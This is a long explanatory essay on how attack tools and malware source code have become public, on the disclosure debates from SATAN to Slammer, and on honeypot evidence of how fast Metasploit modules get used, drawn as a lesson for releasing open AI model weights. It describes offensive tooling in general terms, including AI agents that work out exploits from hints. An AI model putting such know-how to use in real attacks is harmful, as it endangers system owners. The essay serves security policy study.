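# Public Release of Attack Tools and Malware Source Code, and What It Implies for Releasing AI Model Weights

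## How attack code becomes public

Attack code is software written to break into computers, or to control, rob or damage them after a break-in. Over the past three decades, a good deal of it has become public. Security researchers publish tools on purpose. Criminals post their own source code or lose control of it, and they share pirated copies of commercial security-testing software. In 2017, a hacker group put online what were apparently a US spy agency's own tools. Both defenders and attackers can use public code, and people in computer security have long disagreed about who gains more. There is now a similar disagreement about AI developers who publish their models for anyone to download, and attack tools offer a long record for comparison.

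### What the tools are

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to make the software do something its owner did not allow. It usually carries a second piece of code, called the payload. Rapid7's *Glossary*, a reference page for users of the company's testing software Metasploit, describes the payload as code that runs after the exploit succeeds and determines what the attacker can do next. One common payload opens a connection back to the attacker's machine, where a program called a listener waits for it.

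Some public exploits are of little use to a thief. A proof of concept is an exploit published to show that a flaw is real, and its author often leaves it unfinished as an attack tool. Zero-days, which are flaws that somebody exploits before the software's maker has issued a fix, are far more valuable. According to *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, they were then selling for hundreds of thousands of pounds. An exploit loses value once a fix is issued, but it still works against computers without the fix.

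An exploit framework is a program that holds many exploits in one format and runs them in the same way. The standard example is Metasploit, which Rapid7's *Getting Started with Metasploit* describes as an open-source platform made up of modules, standalone pieces of code that each automate a task, with new ones added every week. Some modules contain exploits, some only scan for vulnerable machines, and others gather information from a computer after a break-in. Because the modules share a format, someone who has learned to run one already knows most of what they need to run the next, even if they don't understand the underlying flaw.

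A command-and-control framework, by contrast, is used to control computers that somebody has already broken into. Cobalt Strike, sold by the company Fortra, is the one mentioned most often below. Its implant, the program that runs on the victim's machine, is called Beacon. According to SecurityWeek, a trade news site, Beacon gives its operator control of the infected system and a way to load more software onto it. Metasploit and Cobalt Strike are both offensive security tools, which are built to imitate or carry out attacks and are offered to testers, free or for sale. Their intended users include red teams, the people an organisation hires to attack it and so test its defences.

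Malware is malicious software. A malware family is a group of programs that share much of their code, and a variant is a modified version of one of those programs. A botnet is a large group of infected devices controlled by one operator.

Some malware comes with a builder, a program that produces copies of the malware so that the user need not touch the source code. In *Configuring Zeus*, Hutchings and Clayton describe how this worked for Zeus, a malware family that stole online banking logins. The user wrote a configuration file naming the websites to target, the data to collect and where to send it. The builder encrypted this file and produced a program that would fetch it from a web address after infecting a victim's computer. The kit also included a control server, which gathered the stolen data and showed the user which machines were infected. Using the kit was much easier than writing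 malware from scratch, but Hutchings and Clayton stress that it still took skill and experience. In 2008, a criminal forum user who had a copy of Zeus without a configuration file had to ask other members for one.

### How a break-in proceeds

NCSC divides a typical attack into four stages. The attacker surveys the target for weaknesses, gets into a position to exploit one (by emailing a malicious attachment, for example), breaches the system, and then carries out the purpose of the attack. MITRE ATT&CK, a more detailed catalogue that many security firms use as a shared vocabulary, lists fifteen goals instead. Much of the added detail covers the period between getting in and doing harm, when the attacker tries to keep a foothold, gain higher permissions, steal passwords, move to other machines and communicate with the ones already under control. The harm is either exfiltration (stealing data)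 or impact (manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems).

Most of this sequence involves ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money to restore them. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes gangs that broke into networks through deceptive emails and used illegal copies of Cobalt Strike to spread ransomware across them faster.

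A single public tool normally covers a few of these steps, and the attacker has to find the rest elsewhere. Releasing a tool that makes one step easier therefore changes little for an attacker who is stuck at another. Some steps don't need an ingenious tool. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues reconstructed from Mirai's code how it took over cameras and home routers by trying a short list of common passwords.

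### Six routes to the public

The NCSC distinguishes "commodity" capability, which is openly available and fairly simple to use, from "bespoke" capability, which is developed for a specific purpose and needs specialist knowledge. Bespoke tools usually become commodity tools once their use comes to light, sometimes within days. The agency believes that attackers of all kinds generally try commodity tools first, and that these succeed because so many organisations neglect basic precautions. Bespoke tools have become commodity tools in at least six ways.

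| Route | Example | Who put it out | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by researchers | Metasploit | Its developers and outside contributors | Source code, updated weekly |
| Sold to vetted buyers, then copied illegally | Cobalt Strike | Criminals who stole and altered older versions | A finished program |
| Published by its criminal author | Mirai, 2016 | One of its three creators | Source code |
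| Leaked from a criminal group | Zeus, 2011 | Unknown | Source code |
| Stolen from a state | The Shadow Brokers files, 2017 | An anonymous group, widely thought to have Russian ties | Mostly finished programs |
| Reconstructed from captured samples | Stuxnet, 2011 | Members of the activist network Anonymous | Partial decompiled code |

The strength of the evidence varies from row to row. The Mirai release is well documented: after three men pleaded guilty, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* identified Paras Jha as the person who had posted the code on a criminal forum. It is less clear who released the Zeus code. Virus Bulletin's *Zeus source code leaked* (2011) reported that the Danish firm CSIS had found the full code on underground forums, but nobody could show who had put it there. One theory held that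 its owners had given the code away to create demand for paid extras. Route Fifty's *Bank-robbing ZeuS Trojan returns* (2011) quotes Bradley Anstis of M86 Security, who saw no hard evidence for that or any other account. The theory is somewhat plausible, since Zeus's sellers had for some time been giving away older or weaker versions to attract buyers, as Hutchings and Clayton describe.

The origin of the Shadow Brokers files is uncertain. Roberts (2017), in *Hackers Warn of 'Microsoft Apocalypse' After Latest NSA Leaks*, reported their release on 14 April 2017 and described them as tools that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used against Windows. Schneier on Security's *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools Released by the Shadow Brokers* (2017) was more cautious, using "presumably" when attributing the tools to the NSA and the leak to Russia. The same post counted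 eight Windows flaws in the release. Microsoft had fixed three of them by the presumed date of the theft, in 2012 or 2013. It fixed another in 2014, after someone had used it in a real attack, and the last four only in early 2017, when the NSA told the company about them. The files therefore probably contained several zero-days when they were stolen and none when they were released. Even so, a month after the release, researchers estimated that about a million internet-facing computers were still vulnerable to EternalBlue, one of the leaked exploits, according to SecurityWeek.

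Code also moves from one row of the table to another. About five weeks after the leak, the free testing tool Metasploit included a version of EternalBlue, previously a state secret, in its weekly update (Rapid7, *Metasploit the Power of the Community and EternalBlue*, 2017). Two outside contributors wrote this version because criminals were already using the original.

### Source code, finished programs and decompiled code

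The factor in the table's last column matters at least as much as the route, because it limits what a newcomer can do with the code.

Source code is the text that programmers write, which a compiler translates into the finished program, or binary, that a computer runs. Anyone who has the source can read how the program works, change any part and build a new version. When CSIS found the Zeus source, its staff compiled it in their laboratory and it worked, according to The Hacker News' *Complete ZeuS source code has been leaked* (2011). Mirai's source came out on 30 September 2016, and within five months Antonakakis and colleagues could distinguish dozens of variants run by competing operators. One operator had added an exploit for home routers, which led to an outage at Deutsche Telekom about eight weeks after the release.

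A finished program gives its holder much less than its source code would. They can run it, adjust whatever settings its makers left open, or study it and write an imitation. Illegal copies of Cobalt Strike are as powerful as the paid version, according to Google researchers cited by SecurityWeek, but their users cannot easily upgrade them without a licence. The copies therefore become outdated as Fortra changes the product and defenders learn to recognise the old versions. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* also reports an 80% fall over two years in the unauthorised copies the company sees in use. The Metasploit version of EternalBlue is an imitation, and writing it took unusual skill.

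A leaked builder is more useful to criminals than a single finished program but less useful than source code. Anyone with a builder can make new copies of the malware aimed at new victims, but adding a capability that the builder does not offer generally requires the source code. In 2015 the builder and control panel for ZeusVM, a relative of Zeus, appeared online, and Schick (2015) reported worries that criminals would use them to make their own versions.

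Decompiled code is what an analyst gets by using software to turn a finished program back into something resembling its source code. The recovery is always partial, because compiling discards the names, comments and much of the structure that tell a human reader what each part is for. Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged industrial equipment, became the best-known example in February 2011, when members of Anonymous broke into the security consultancy HBGary and found a decompiled version among its emails. Anonymous claimed to have the source code, but The Register's *Anonymous hacktivists* (2011) pointed out that the links it posted led to what purported to be a partial decompile. Snorre Fagerland of the Norwegian security firm Norman told the Mail & Guardian that with a decompiled version "you lose almost all context to its abilities".

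Decompilation was only part of what made Stuxnet hard to reuse. The finished worm was already widely available, as one expert remarked in Fox News' *Anonymous Hackers Release Stuxnet Worm Online*, and Orla Cox of the security firm Symantec thought an attack with Anonymous's copy was possible but would take a lot of work. Part of that work was changing the target. According to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), Stuxnet's purpose was to reprogram the controllers of a particular industrial system or a set of similar ones. Anyone hoping to reuse it would have had to aim it at something else, even with the complete source code.

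### The question for model weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. The developer has no control over the copies, and anyone who has one can train it further on other material.

The question about attack tools is whether releasing them mainly helped defenders or attackers, compared with what would have happened otherwise. People debating AI releases use the term "marginal risk" for the harm a release adds beyond what attackers could already do.

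Counting attacks that used public tools does not show how many of them happened because the tools were public. Much of the evidence is incident response data, the records that security firms keep of the break-ins they investigate for clients. These records can show that an attacker used a public tool, but investigators can rarely find out whether the attacker would otherwise have bought something similar, written a substitute or given up.

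Claims about the benefits need the same care, because defenders would have learned some of what they got from the Mirai release anyway. Antonakakis and colleagues relied on the published source code in designing their study. For example, they used text from it to write a detection rule, a pattern that lets security software recognise a known tool or its behaviour, and the rule identified 141 of the 151 programs that their decoy devices had caught. But the network company Akamai had already worked out from captured samples how the attackers sent commands to infected devices, and it was logging those commands by 27 September 2016, three days before the source code was published.

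Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, wrote that there was hardly any evidence for either side of the dispute over free offensive security tools, and set out to provide some by searching malware for code taken from public tools.

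## Why researchers publish attack tools, and the case against it

The dispute Litvak described was at least 25 years old by 2020. People on both sides want fewer break-ins, but they disagree about who gains more from published attack code and how much responsibility a researcher bears for what strangers do with it.

### SATAN

In April 1995 two programmers, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, released a free network scanner named SATAN on the internet. It listed the common security flaws it recognised on a network, with a tutorial on each explaining the danger and the remedy. It did not exploit the flaws. In their announcement, *What SATAN Is* (1995), they admitted that the program was "a two-edged sword" but expected it to be of little use to intruders, who had long been exploiting these well-known flaws with far more capable tools. Farmer and Venema had such tools too, but had decided not to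 release them.

Critics replied that the flaws were public but hard to look up. *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* (Brown, 1995) reported that in practice only dedicated network administrators knew where to find the information, and that SATAN made it available to anyone who ran the program. One industry newspaper compared the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". CERT, a US centre set up in 1988 to deal with security emergencies, warned that intruders were likely to use SATAN too, because it was easy to use, widely available and able to scan distant networks.

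Farmer was then in charge of security at the computer maker Silicon Graphics. He told Farrow (2014), in *Interview with Dan Farmer*, that the company told him to release SATAN only to its customers, turn it into a company product, drop it or leave, and he left. He later remarked that the internet had survived. That is weak evidence that releasing SATAN did little harm, since the internet would also have survived many more break-ins.

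### Full disclosure and "information anarchy"

By the time of SATAN, some researchers had already lost patience with keeping flaws quiet. Schneier (2001) described their reasons in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. Researchers used to report a flaw to CERT, which checked it, told the software's maker and published the details only once a fix was ready. Makers therefore had little reason to hurry. Some threatened the researchers, and many flaws stayed open for years. The "full disclosure" movement began publishing flaws on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, where customers and journalists could see them, and makers started fixing things faster. Schneier thought demonstration code was necessary because, without it, a maker could dismiss a flaw as theoretical and nobody outside the company could check that the fix worked.

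In October 2001 the head of Microsoft's Security Response Center criticized the publication of attack tools in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001). Culp pointed to five worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, which had caused havoc over the previous year. All five used flaws that somebody had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting, and in some cases the worm's author had copied the published code down to the file names.

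Culp also rejected the supposed benefits of publishing exploits. He argued that administrators can install a fix without knowing how to exploit the flaw, much as people can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. Publication had not frightened people into installing fixes either, since some fixes had been available for a year when the worms arrived. Culp still wanted researchers to announce flaws, say which products were affected and explain what to do, but to leave out instructions for exploiting the flaws. He conceded that clever criminals would still write worms without the instructions, but said novices would find it harder.

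The copied code is good evidence that worm writers used what researchers had published, but it doesn't show that they would have failed without it. Culp also had an obvious interest, since Microsoft made much of the software under attack. Schneier remarked that it is easier to suppress news of a flaw than to fix it. When Culp compared full disclosure to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema, Elias Levy, who ran Bugtraq, replied that the cinema was on fire (Levy, 2001).

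Schneier described the trade-off with a graph of the danger from one flaw over time, which he called the window of exposure. The danger grows as more people learn of the flaw. It jumps when someone writes a tool, because people who don't understand the flaw can then exploit it, and copies of the tool cost nothing. It falls when the maker issues a fix, though never to zero, because many people don't install it. The total danger is the area under the curve. Supporters of secrecy hope to shrink that area by slowing the spread of knowledge, while supporters of disclosure hope to shrink it by getting the fix out sooner.

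Schneier believed the previous eight years or so had shown that disclosure was a much better policy, though he gave no figures. But he agreed with Culp that handing out easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal. They disagreed about demonstration code, which falls between disclosing a flaw and handing out an easy-to-use exploit, and a worm soon provided a test case.

### Litchfield and Slammer

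David Litchfield, of the British firm NGSSoftware, found a flaw in SQL Server, Microsoft's database software, and Microsoft issued a fix in July 2002. In August Litchfield described the flaw at the Black Hat security conference, published code that demonstrated it and urged people to install the fix. In late January 2003 the Slammer worm spread rapidly through servers that still lacked the fix.

On 29 January Litchfield (2003) wrote on Bugtraq that the worm's author had used his code as a template. The worm contained the same memory addresses and the same run of filler instructions in the same place. Its payload was different, though, and Litchfield concluded that the author knew how to write such exploits and could have managed without the template. He thought his code had probably saved the author "around 20 or so minutes".

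Estimates like this rarely come from somebody who knew the published code so well, but Litchfield had a reason to prefer a small number. His estimate also covers only the time needed to write the exploit, not whether the worm's author would have picked this flaw if a conference talk had not drawn attention to it.

Litchfield changed his mind several times. *The Washington Post* of 29 January quoted him as saying he would probably stop publishing such code (reposted to Bugtraq in Smith (2003), *David Litchfield talks about the SQL Worm in the Washington Post*). In his own post that day he was undecided, and worried that a future worm might disable emergency phone lines and kill people. He then received more than 100 replies, all asking him to continue, and told eWeek that he would probably decide case by case and wait for a grace period before publishing (*Slammer Worm Raises Bigger Security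 Questions*). *NGS Researchers to Continue Sharing Code* (Fisher, 2003) reported that by 5 February the "brief crisis of conscience" was over and the firm would go on publishing.

Leyden (2003), in *Slammer*, reported Litchfield's reasons for publishing exploit code. His main one was that a fix reveals the flaw. Anyone with the right skills can compare the program before and after the fix, see within minutes what changed, and soon write an exploit. He thought thousands of people could do this, so withholding the code would mostly deprive defenders. With full details, the makers of intrusion detectors and scanners could update their products sooner, and administrators could adjust their firewalls. Seven of his correspondents had also used proof-of-concept code to argue successfully for a bigger security budget. But these correspondents read a full-disclosure mailing list, and a poll of people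 whose servers Slammer had hit might have gone differently.

In November 2003, at a conference at Stanford, Litchfield said that he had stopped publishing proof-of-concept code after all. According to Bennett, in *Cybersecurity, Research, and Disclosure Conference*, someone asked why he had stopped if the code had saved the worm's author only 20 minutes, and he replied, "Because 20 minutes is still 20 minutes." He still thought the code had made little difference to the attack, but he no longer wanted to contribute to one. Somebody else asked how people could check that a fix worked if nobody published the code. According to notes taken by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, he answered that fixes ought to work every time, which did not really address the problem.

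Another speaker, Gerhard Eschelbeck of the scanning company Qualys, presented data showing that owners took about 30 days to fix half of the systems with a given critical flaw. At that rate, an exploit published on the same day as the fix would work on about eight times as many machines as one published three months later. This is a strong argument for the grace period that Litchfield had considered in January. A grace period does little for owners who never install the fix, though, and Eschelbeck also found that old flaws kept coming back as people reinstalled software.

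### The argument over free tools

The dispute resumed in 2019 over whole toolkits for use after a break-in. Andrew Thompson worked for the security firm FireEye, whose Mandiant division investigates break-ins for clients. In an essay titled "Misconceptions: Unrestricted Release of Offensive Security Tools", he accepted that attacking a client's network is a good way to test it and that testers need tools, but he objected to putting those tools on the public internet. Attackers have limited money and staff, he argued, and a free tool saves them from having to develop their own. As evidence from real break-ins, he cited the hacking group APT33, which FireEye had linked to Iran. The group was using Metasploit, the command-and-control framework Empire, and Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from a Windows computer's memory.

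Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security strategist at FireEye, argued in *Security community tools help intruders* that defenders had spent a decade trying to make break-ins more expensive while researchers were making them cheaper. He added that investigators can sometimes identify a group by a tool that only it uses, but learn very little from a tool that everybody has. He also wrote that the most skilled groups attack relatively few organisations, whereas any criminal can use a published tool against anyone.

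The most common reply was that capable attackers would write their own tools. Miessler, who writes a security newsletter, quoted the researcher Amit Serper, who thought that state hackers without Empire would build something unknown, as they often did already. In *Adding to the Dialogue*, a blogger sympathetic to Thompson called this the best argument on the other side and accepted that they would. But this would take money and time that they could not spend on something else, and a lot depends on how much of each they would need. Investigators often find skilled groups using public tools but, as Bejtlich conceded, they can't tell whether a group has put its own tools aside or never had any.

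Defenders also say they need realistic tools. A red team that uses the same tools as criminals can show a client what would happen in a real attack, and newcomers can learn from free software. Sometimes the benefit extends well beyond the organisations that pay for testing. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (2019), an outline of arguments on both sides, credits Mimikatz with leading to new protections in Windows, including Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets where the rest of the system can't read them.

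However, many organisations cannot learn from a test because they have nobody to act on the results. Miessler quoted a post citing a 2018 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 35% of 3,160 organisations with a chief information officer had no security staff. He favoured more public tools wherever defenders could learn from them, and was willing to discuss controls where they could not.

A third reply was that hidden tools are harder to detect. An anonymous response to Thompson, *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, pointed out that security companies can study a public tool and write detection rules for it, so an attacker who uses it unchanged saves time but is more likely to be caught. The response also doubted that restrictions could work, given the illegal copies of Cobalt Strike and the NSA's failure to keep its own tools secret. *Adding to the Dialogue* reasonably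 objects that public tools improve detection only for organisations that put new rules in place quickly. The blogger suspected that few did, and suggested a survey to find out.

Some people took a middle position. Bejtlich saw no point in asking researchers to keep their work private, but wanted them to publish advice on detection and defence along with each tool. SpecterOps, a firm whose staff have written several popular offensive tools, had already promised to do this (*A Push Toward Transparency*, 2018). Caudill (2020), in *Utilitarian Nightmare*, proposed judging each release by its likely consequences, including whether an attacker of average skill could exploit the flaw without the tool, whether users have had time to install a fix, and whether they can find out in some other way if they are vulnerable. A researcher often has to guess the answers. Caudill had once published an article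 on the mistakes in a piece of ransomware's encryption so that victims could recover their files. He knew that the criminals might read it and correct the mistakes, and he still wasn't sure he had been right to publish it.

### Published techniques as training data

Patrick Fussell, who runs simulated attacks at IBM, used to believe that sharing attack techniques among professionals usually did more good than harm, but he thinks AI has changed that balance. One reason for his earlier view was that less experienced attackers had to read carefully, set up a test system and work through failures before they could use a published technique, which gave defenders time. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* (2026), he argues that blog posts, code and conference talks now become training data for AI models, and that these models can help such attackers put together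 a whole attack.

Fussell expects the most advanced work to move into private groups, and sees early signs of this in conference talks that leave out the code. He admits that the field would be harder for newcomers to enter, and that security companies writing detection rules from public research would need other sources. But new techniques would stay effective for longer, including for the professionals who test defences.

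He offers no measurements, and his remedy works only if models need the published material, which they may not need much of. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, dated 22 August 2026, Madhavapeddy (2026) described fixing a flaw in a web library for the OCaml programming language. Minutes after he made the proposed fix public, his server logged attempts to exploit the flaw. He then found that his own AI agents could work out the exploit from a rough idea of the problem. The logs come from one server and do not prove that AI was behind the attempts, but the experiment with his own agents is stronger evidence. In 2003 Litchfield thought that thousands of people could rebuild an exploit from a fix. If anyone with a good model can now do it from a hint, keeping exploit code private protects much less than it used to.

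Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the faster pace. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI should not override a disclosure process that depends on people and trust. In *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*, Poireault (July 2026) interviewed a researcher who had published more than 30 proofs of concept without first reporting the flaws.

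### Four claims that evidence can test

Evidence cannot settle whether 20 minutes is enough to make a researcher partly responsible for a worm. But much of the dispute depends on four factual claims, and either side could be right about some and wrong about others.

- Publication brings attacks forward. If it does, attacks on a flaw should start sooner, or increase sharply, once working code is public. A simple comparison can mislead, because researchers may prefer to write code for the flaws that criminals would have attacked first anyway.
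- Publication widens attacks, by giving more people the means to carry them out and so putting more victims at risk. Evidence for this would include unskilled attackers using public tools for things they could not do before. Litvak's search for public code in malware helps to show who uses the tools.
- Publication speeds up defence. Makers should issue fixes sooner, owners should install them sooner, and detection rules should appear sooner than they would have otherwise. The gain is small if the organisations that criminals attack are the ones that never install the fixes or the rules.
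- Attackers would have had equivalents anyway. Records of break-ins rarely settle this, but other evidence can help, such as what attackers were already using before a release, what they paid for private tools, and what they did when they lost access to a public one. The answer probably differs between a state agency and a teenager with a downloaded kit.

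## Metasploit and how quickly attackers used its modules

Metasploit is convenient for testing whether publishing an exploit leads to earlier attacks. Its developers announced when they added each exploit, so researchers can compare those dates with the traffic that reached decoy computers.

### One format for many exploits

HD Moore started Metasploit in 2003 while working for a small security consultancy. He recalled in *Metasploit and Money* (2010) that the firm's testers relied on a large collection of public and semi-underground exploits, which three attempts had failed to organize adequately. His managers had no time for a development project, so he began one for fun. He first designed it as a game, with the target network as the map and the exploits as weapons.

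After six months he had found the same faults in almost all public exploit code. Many exploits make a program jump to the place in memory where the attacker has put a payload. Authors often wrote one fixed address into the code, although the right address can differ between versions of the target. They put an old payload in the same file, and they rarely noted how much room the flaw left for a payload or which characters it could not contain. Anyone who wanted a different payload, or had a slightly different target, had to work out these details again on a test machine.

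Metasploit keeps exploits and payloads in separate modules. Each exploit module targets one flaw and records the limits that the flaw places on the payload, and the framework fits the chosen payload to those limits. A new module of either kind therefore works immediately with many existing modules of the other. Version 2.0, released in April 2004, had 19 exploits and 27 payloads, or 513 possible pairs, though not every payload suited every exploit. Users chose the exploit and payload through one interface.

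Most people who responded to version 1.0, released in October 2003 with 11 exploits, thought it was a terrible idea or badly programmed. The author of one especially nasty email became the second developer. Experienced exploit writers dismissed version 2.0 as a toy for script kiddies, meaning unskilled attackers who run other people's tools. According to Moore, they had missed that the team had rewritten all 19 exploits from scratch and greatly improved most of them. The core developers later usually rewrote an outside contributor's first two or three modules completely, while still crediting the contributor. An exploit in Metasploit can therefore be much more usable than the proof of concept it started from.

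Version 3.0, a complete rewrite in another programming language, followed in early 2007. By then a security company had released a commercial product with exploits based on Metasploit's, which the licence allowed. The developers were annoyed that the company gave nothing back, so they adopted a stricter licence. They returned to a permissive one in 2008, when two of the three core members had left and Moore needed new recruits. On 21 October 2009 Moore announced in *Metasploit Rising* (2009) that Rapid7 had bought the project. The company would pay five full-time developers, and Moore insisted that the core software would stay free and open, according to Risky Business' *H D Moore sells Metasploit*.

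Some contributors disliked working on a company's product, but many more people joined. Rapid7 (2014) counted 17 contributors in 2009 and about 150 in 2014. Rapid7's *Metasploit 2025 Annual Wrap-Up* lists 66 contributors for 2025, 41 of them new, and 139 new modules. The company may not have counted contributors the same way each time.

Metasploit now has about 4,500 modules, according to Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 6.5 Released* (2026). The July 2026 version has a server through which AI models can operate the program. Twelve of the server's 16 functions only look up information. The other four, which include running a module against a target, stay off until the user turns them on. This default protects testers from an AI agent that does more than they wanted, but an attacker can turn the functions on too.

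### Four years of honeypot traffic

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, searched almost four years of honeypot records for traces of Metasploit. A honeypot is a decoy computer with no legitimate users, so whoever contacts it is probably attacking or scanning. The records came from about 50 sensors in 30 countries, each imitating three computers. The researchers wanted to measure the activity of script kiddies and chose Metasploit as the tool such people were most likely to use. Comparable commercial products already existed for those who could afford them, but Ramirez-Silva and Dacier quote a survey saying that Metasploit "brought this capability to the masses".

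The network's operators had already sorted its traffic into clusters of internet addresses that had interacted with a sensor in nearly the same way, for example by contacting the same services in the same order and sending similar numbers of packets. Machines in one cluster were probably running the same tool, although one tool can produce several clusters and two tools can produce the same one.

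Ramirez-Silva and Dacier attacked one of their own sensors in a laboratory to find out what Metasploit attacks looked like in its data. They ran each exploit with every available payload against every combination of the three decoys, leaving out exploits that wait for the victim to make contact, because the decoys never initiate contact. This produced about 4,000 recordings covering 132 exploits. The recordings matched about 19,000 of the roughly 150,000 clusters in the database, but many of these matches had to be false. One exploit matched 3,287 clusters, probably because other tools attacked the same service in a similar way.

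They then used release dates to remove the false matches. For each cluster, they looked up the day the matching exploit first appeared in Metasploit. A cluster had to be new at about that time, or unusually active on some day within five days of the release. Its busiest day in the whole record also had to fall within five days of the release. Only 700 clusters met both conditions.

Activity in these 700 clusters began to climb the day before release, peaked the day after, and had largely stopped a day or so later. The attacking machines were in 72 countries, with 21% of them in the United States. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier had expected a slower rise and fall as word spread among script kiddies. They concluded that the users were well organised, watched for new releases, and probably had networks of infected machines ready to try them everywhere at once. They wanted people who publish modules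 to know whom they were helping, but did not call for secrecy.

### How much the filter explains

The filter produced part of this result. It kept only clusters whose busiest day fell close to a release, so the combined activity was bound to peak there. It also excluded any exploit that attackers took up heavily three months later, a pattern one would expect if criminals built a module into a worm or a botnet. The study therefore shows that some bursts of activity near a release were short, but not that attackers lose interest in a module within days.

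If the busiest days of the 19,000 clusters had nothing to do with Metasploit and were spread evenly over the four years, roughly 140 clusters would have passed the test by chance, because the eleven-day window around a release covers about 0.75% of that time. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier found 700, five times as many. Chance peaks would also have been spread over all eleven days, but the observed peaks were concentrated around the day after release. The rapid first use is therefore probably real.

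Their second sample is weaker. They repeated the search around the dates of later Metasploit versions, in case a new version revived interest in old exploits, and found about 1,300 more clusters. But each exploit had up to seven such dates, and seven windows cover about 5% of the four years, so as many as 960 of these clusters could be due to chance. In a third search, they dropped the rule about the busiest day and took clusters that first appeared within two days of any version's release. This added only 80 clusters, which also showed a burst just after release, though the way they were chosen again favoured that result.

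In the second sample, activity peaked before the release date. Nearly 230 machines, mostly in Germany and Spain, used one exploit against just two sensors the day before its module was released. Almost 100 machines, mostly in China, used another against sensors around the world two days before its release. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier took this as evidence that attackers use some exploits before they become public. That may be right, but a module's release date is the day it joined Metasploit, and Moore's team often started from exploits that were already circulating, so the early attackers may have got the code elsewhere.

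The researchers promised in their abstract to show what fraction of all attacks Metasploit accounted for, but they never gave that figure. The three samples make up about 1.4% of the clusters in the database, but this is not a share of attacks because some clusters contain far more attacking machines than others. The researchers described the number of attacks as fairly small, and explained that their sensors covered very few addresses and would mostly catch attackers scanning the whole internet. The sensors would therefore have missed most uses of Metasploit against one chosen company.

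The evidence that the users were organised is also weaker than the evidence on timing. A few curious people with access to many machines could have produced the same short burst, and the simple decoys could not reveal what an attacker would have done after getting in. Still, attacks within days of publicity are now normal. Rapid7 figures reported by Pogorelec (2026) show that 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure, counted from when the flaw becomes known, not from when somebody publishes an exploit.

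### BlueKeep

In 2019 attackers had to wait almost four months for a usable public exploit of BlueKeep, a widely watched flaw in Windows Remote Desktop Services. This service lets people operate a Windows computer from a distance. The flaw affected Windows 7 and several older versions.

Microsoft issued a fix on 14 May 2019. Its *Prevent a worm by updating Remote Desktop Services (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) called the flaw "wormable" because attackers could exploit it without a password or any action by the victim, so malware could spread from one machine to the next, as the WannaCry ransomware had in 2017 using EternalBlue. Microsoft had seen no attacks, but it took the unusual step of also fixing Windows XP and Windows 2003, which it no longer supported.

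About two weeks later, Microsoft's *A reminder to update your systems to prevent a worm* (2019) warned customers again. Microsoft was now confident that an exploit existed, and it cited reports that nearly a million computers directly connected to the internet were still vulnerable. It acknowledged that malware might never use BlueKeep but advised against counting on that. It also pointed out that WannaCry had struck almost two months after the release of the fix for the flaw it used. By about this time, McAfee, Kaspersky and Check Point had all developed their own exploits, according to Security Affairs' *Internet scans found nearly one million systems vulnerable to BlueKeep*.

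On 4 June NSA (2019) also warned that exploit code would probably be widely available soon and that criminals might use it to spread ransomware. Bitsight's *State of BlueKeep Exposure & Insight Into Affected Systems* reported that about 81% of the machines found vulnerable on 31 May were still unpatched in late July.

Rapid7 published a Metasploit module on 6 September, 115 days after the fix. In *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019), Rapid7 argued that defenders who rely on free software need the same capabilities as attackers, and hoped that outside developers would help make the exploit more reliable. By default, the module only checked whether a machine looked vulnerable. To exploit the machine, the user had to supply details about it, and a wrong choice crashed it. The exploit worked on server versions of Windows only if someone had changed a particular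 setting. Rapid7 also noted that attackers had been much less active than it expected, while just over a million machines were still exposed.

In Microsoft's data, crashes of Remote Desktop Services rose from 10 a day to 100 a day, starting on the day the module was released. Microsoft's *The new CVE-2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks explained* (2019) identifies the unstable module as the likely cause. The increase fits the rapid first use that Ramirez-Silva and Dacier saw, but testers and curious administrators may have caused some of the crashes on their own machines.

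Clearer evidence of attacks came later, when honeypots run by outside researchers began crashing on 23 October. On 2 November the security researcher Kevin Beaumont reported that his own were crashing too. He shared a record of one crash with the security firm Kryptos Logic, whose analysts found code matching the Metasploit module. The attackers were installing a coin miner, a program that uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency. Kryptos Logic's *BlueKeep (CVE 2019-0708) exploitation spotted in the wild* (2019) attributed the campaign to a probable "low-level actor" using a ready-made testing tool, and found no surge in scanning like the one during WannaCry.

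WannaCry had infected hundreds of thousands of computers, but six months after the BlueKeep fix there was no worm, and Microsoft knew of no verified attack that had used the flaw to deliver ransomware. The module's instability probably limited the damage, since a worm that crashes many of its targets spreads poorly. Kryptos Logic suggested that attackers may also have each waited for someone else to go first, knowing they would have only one chance to use the flaw on a large scale.

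The coin miners are still fairly good evidence that publishing exploits widens attacks. Microsoft traced them to servers used in an earlier mining campaign in September, and concluded that the same people were probably behind both. These attackers had been infecting computers without BlueKeep and added it once a free exploit was available. Several security firms had had working exploits since the spring, but the attackers seem to have lacked the skill or the motive to build their own.

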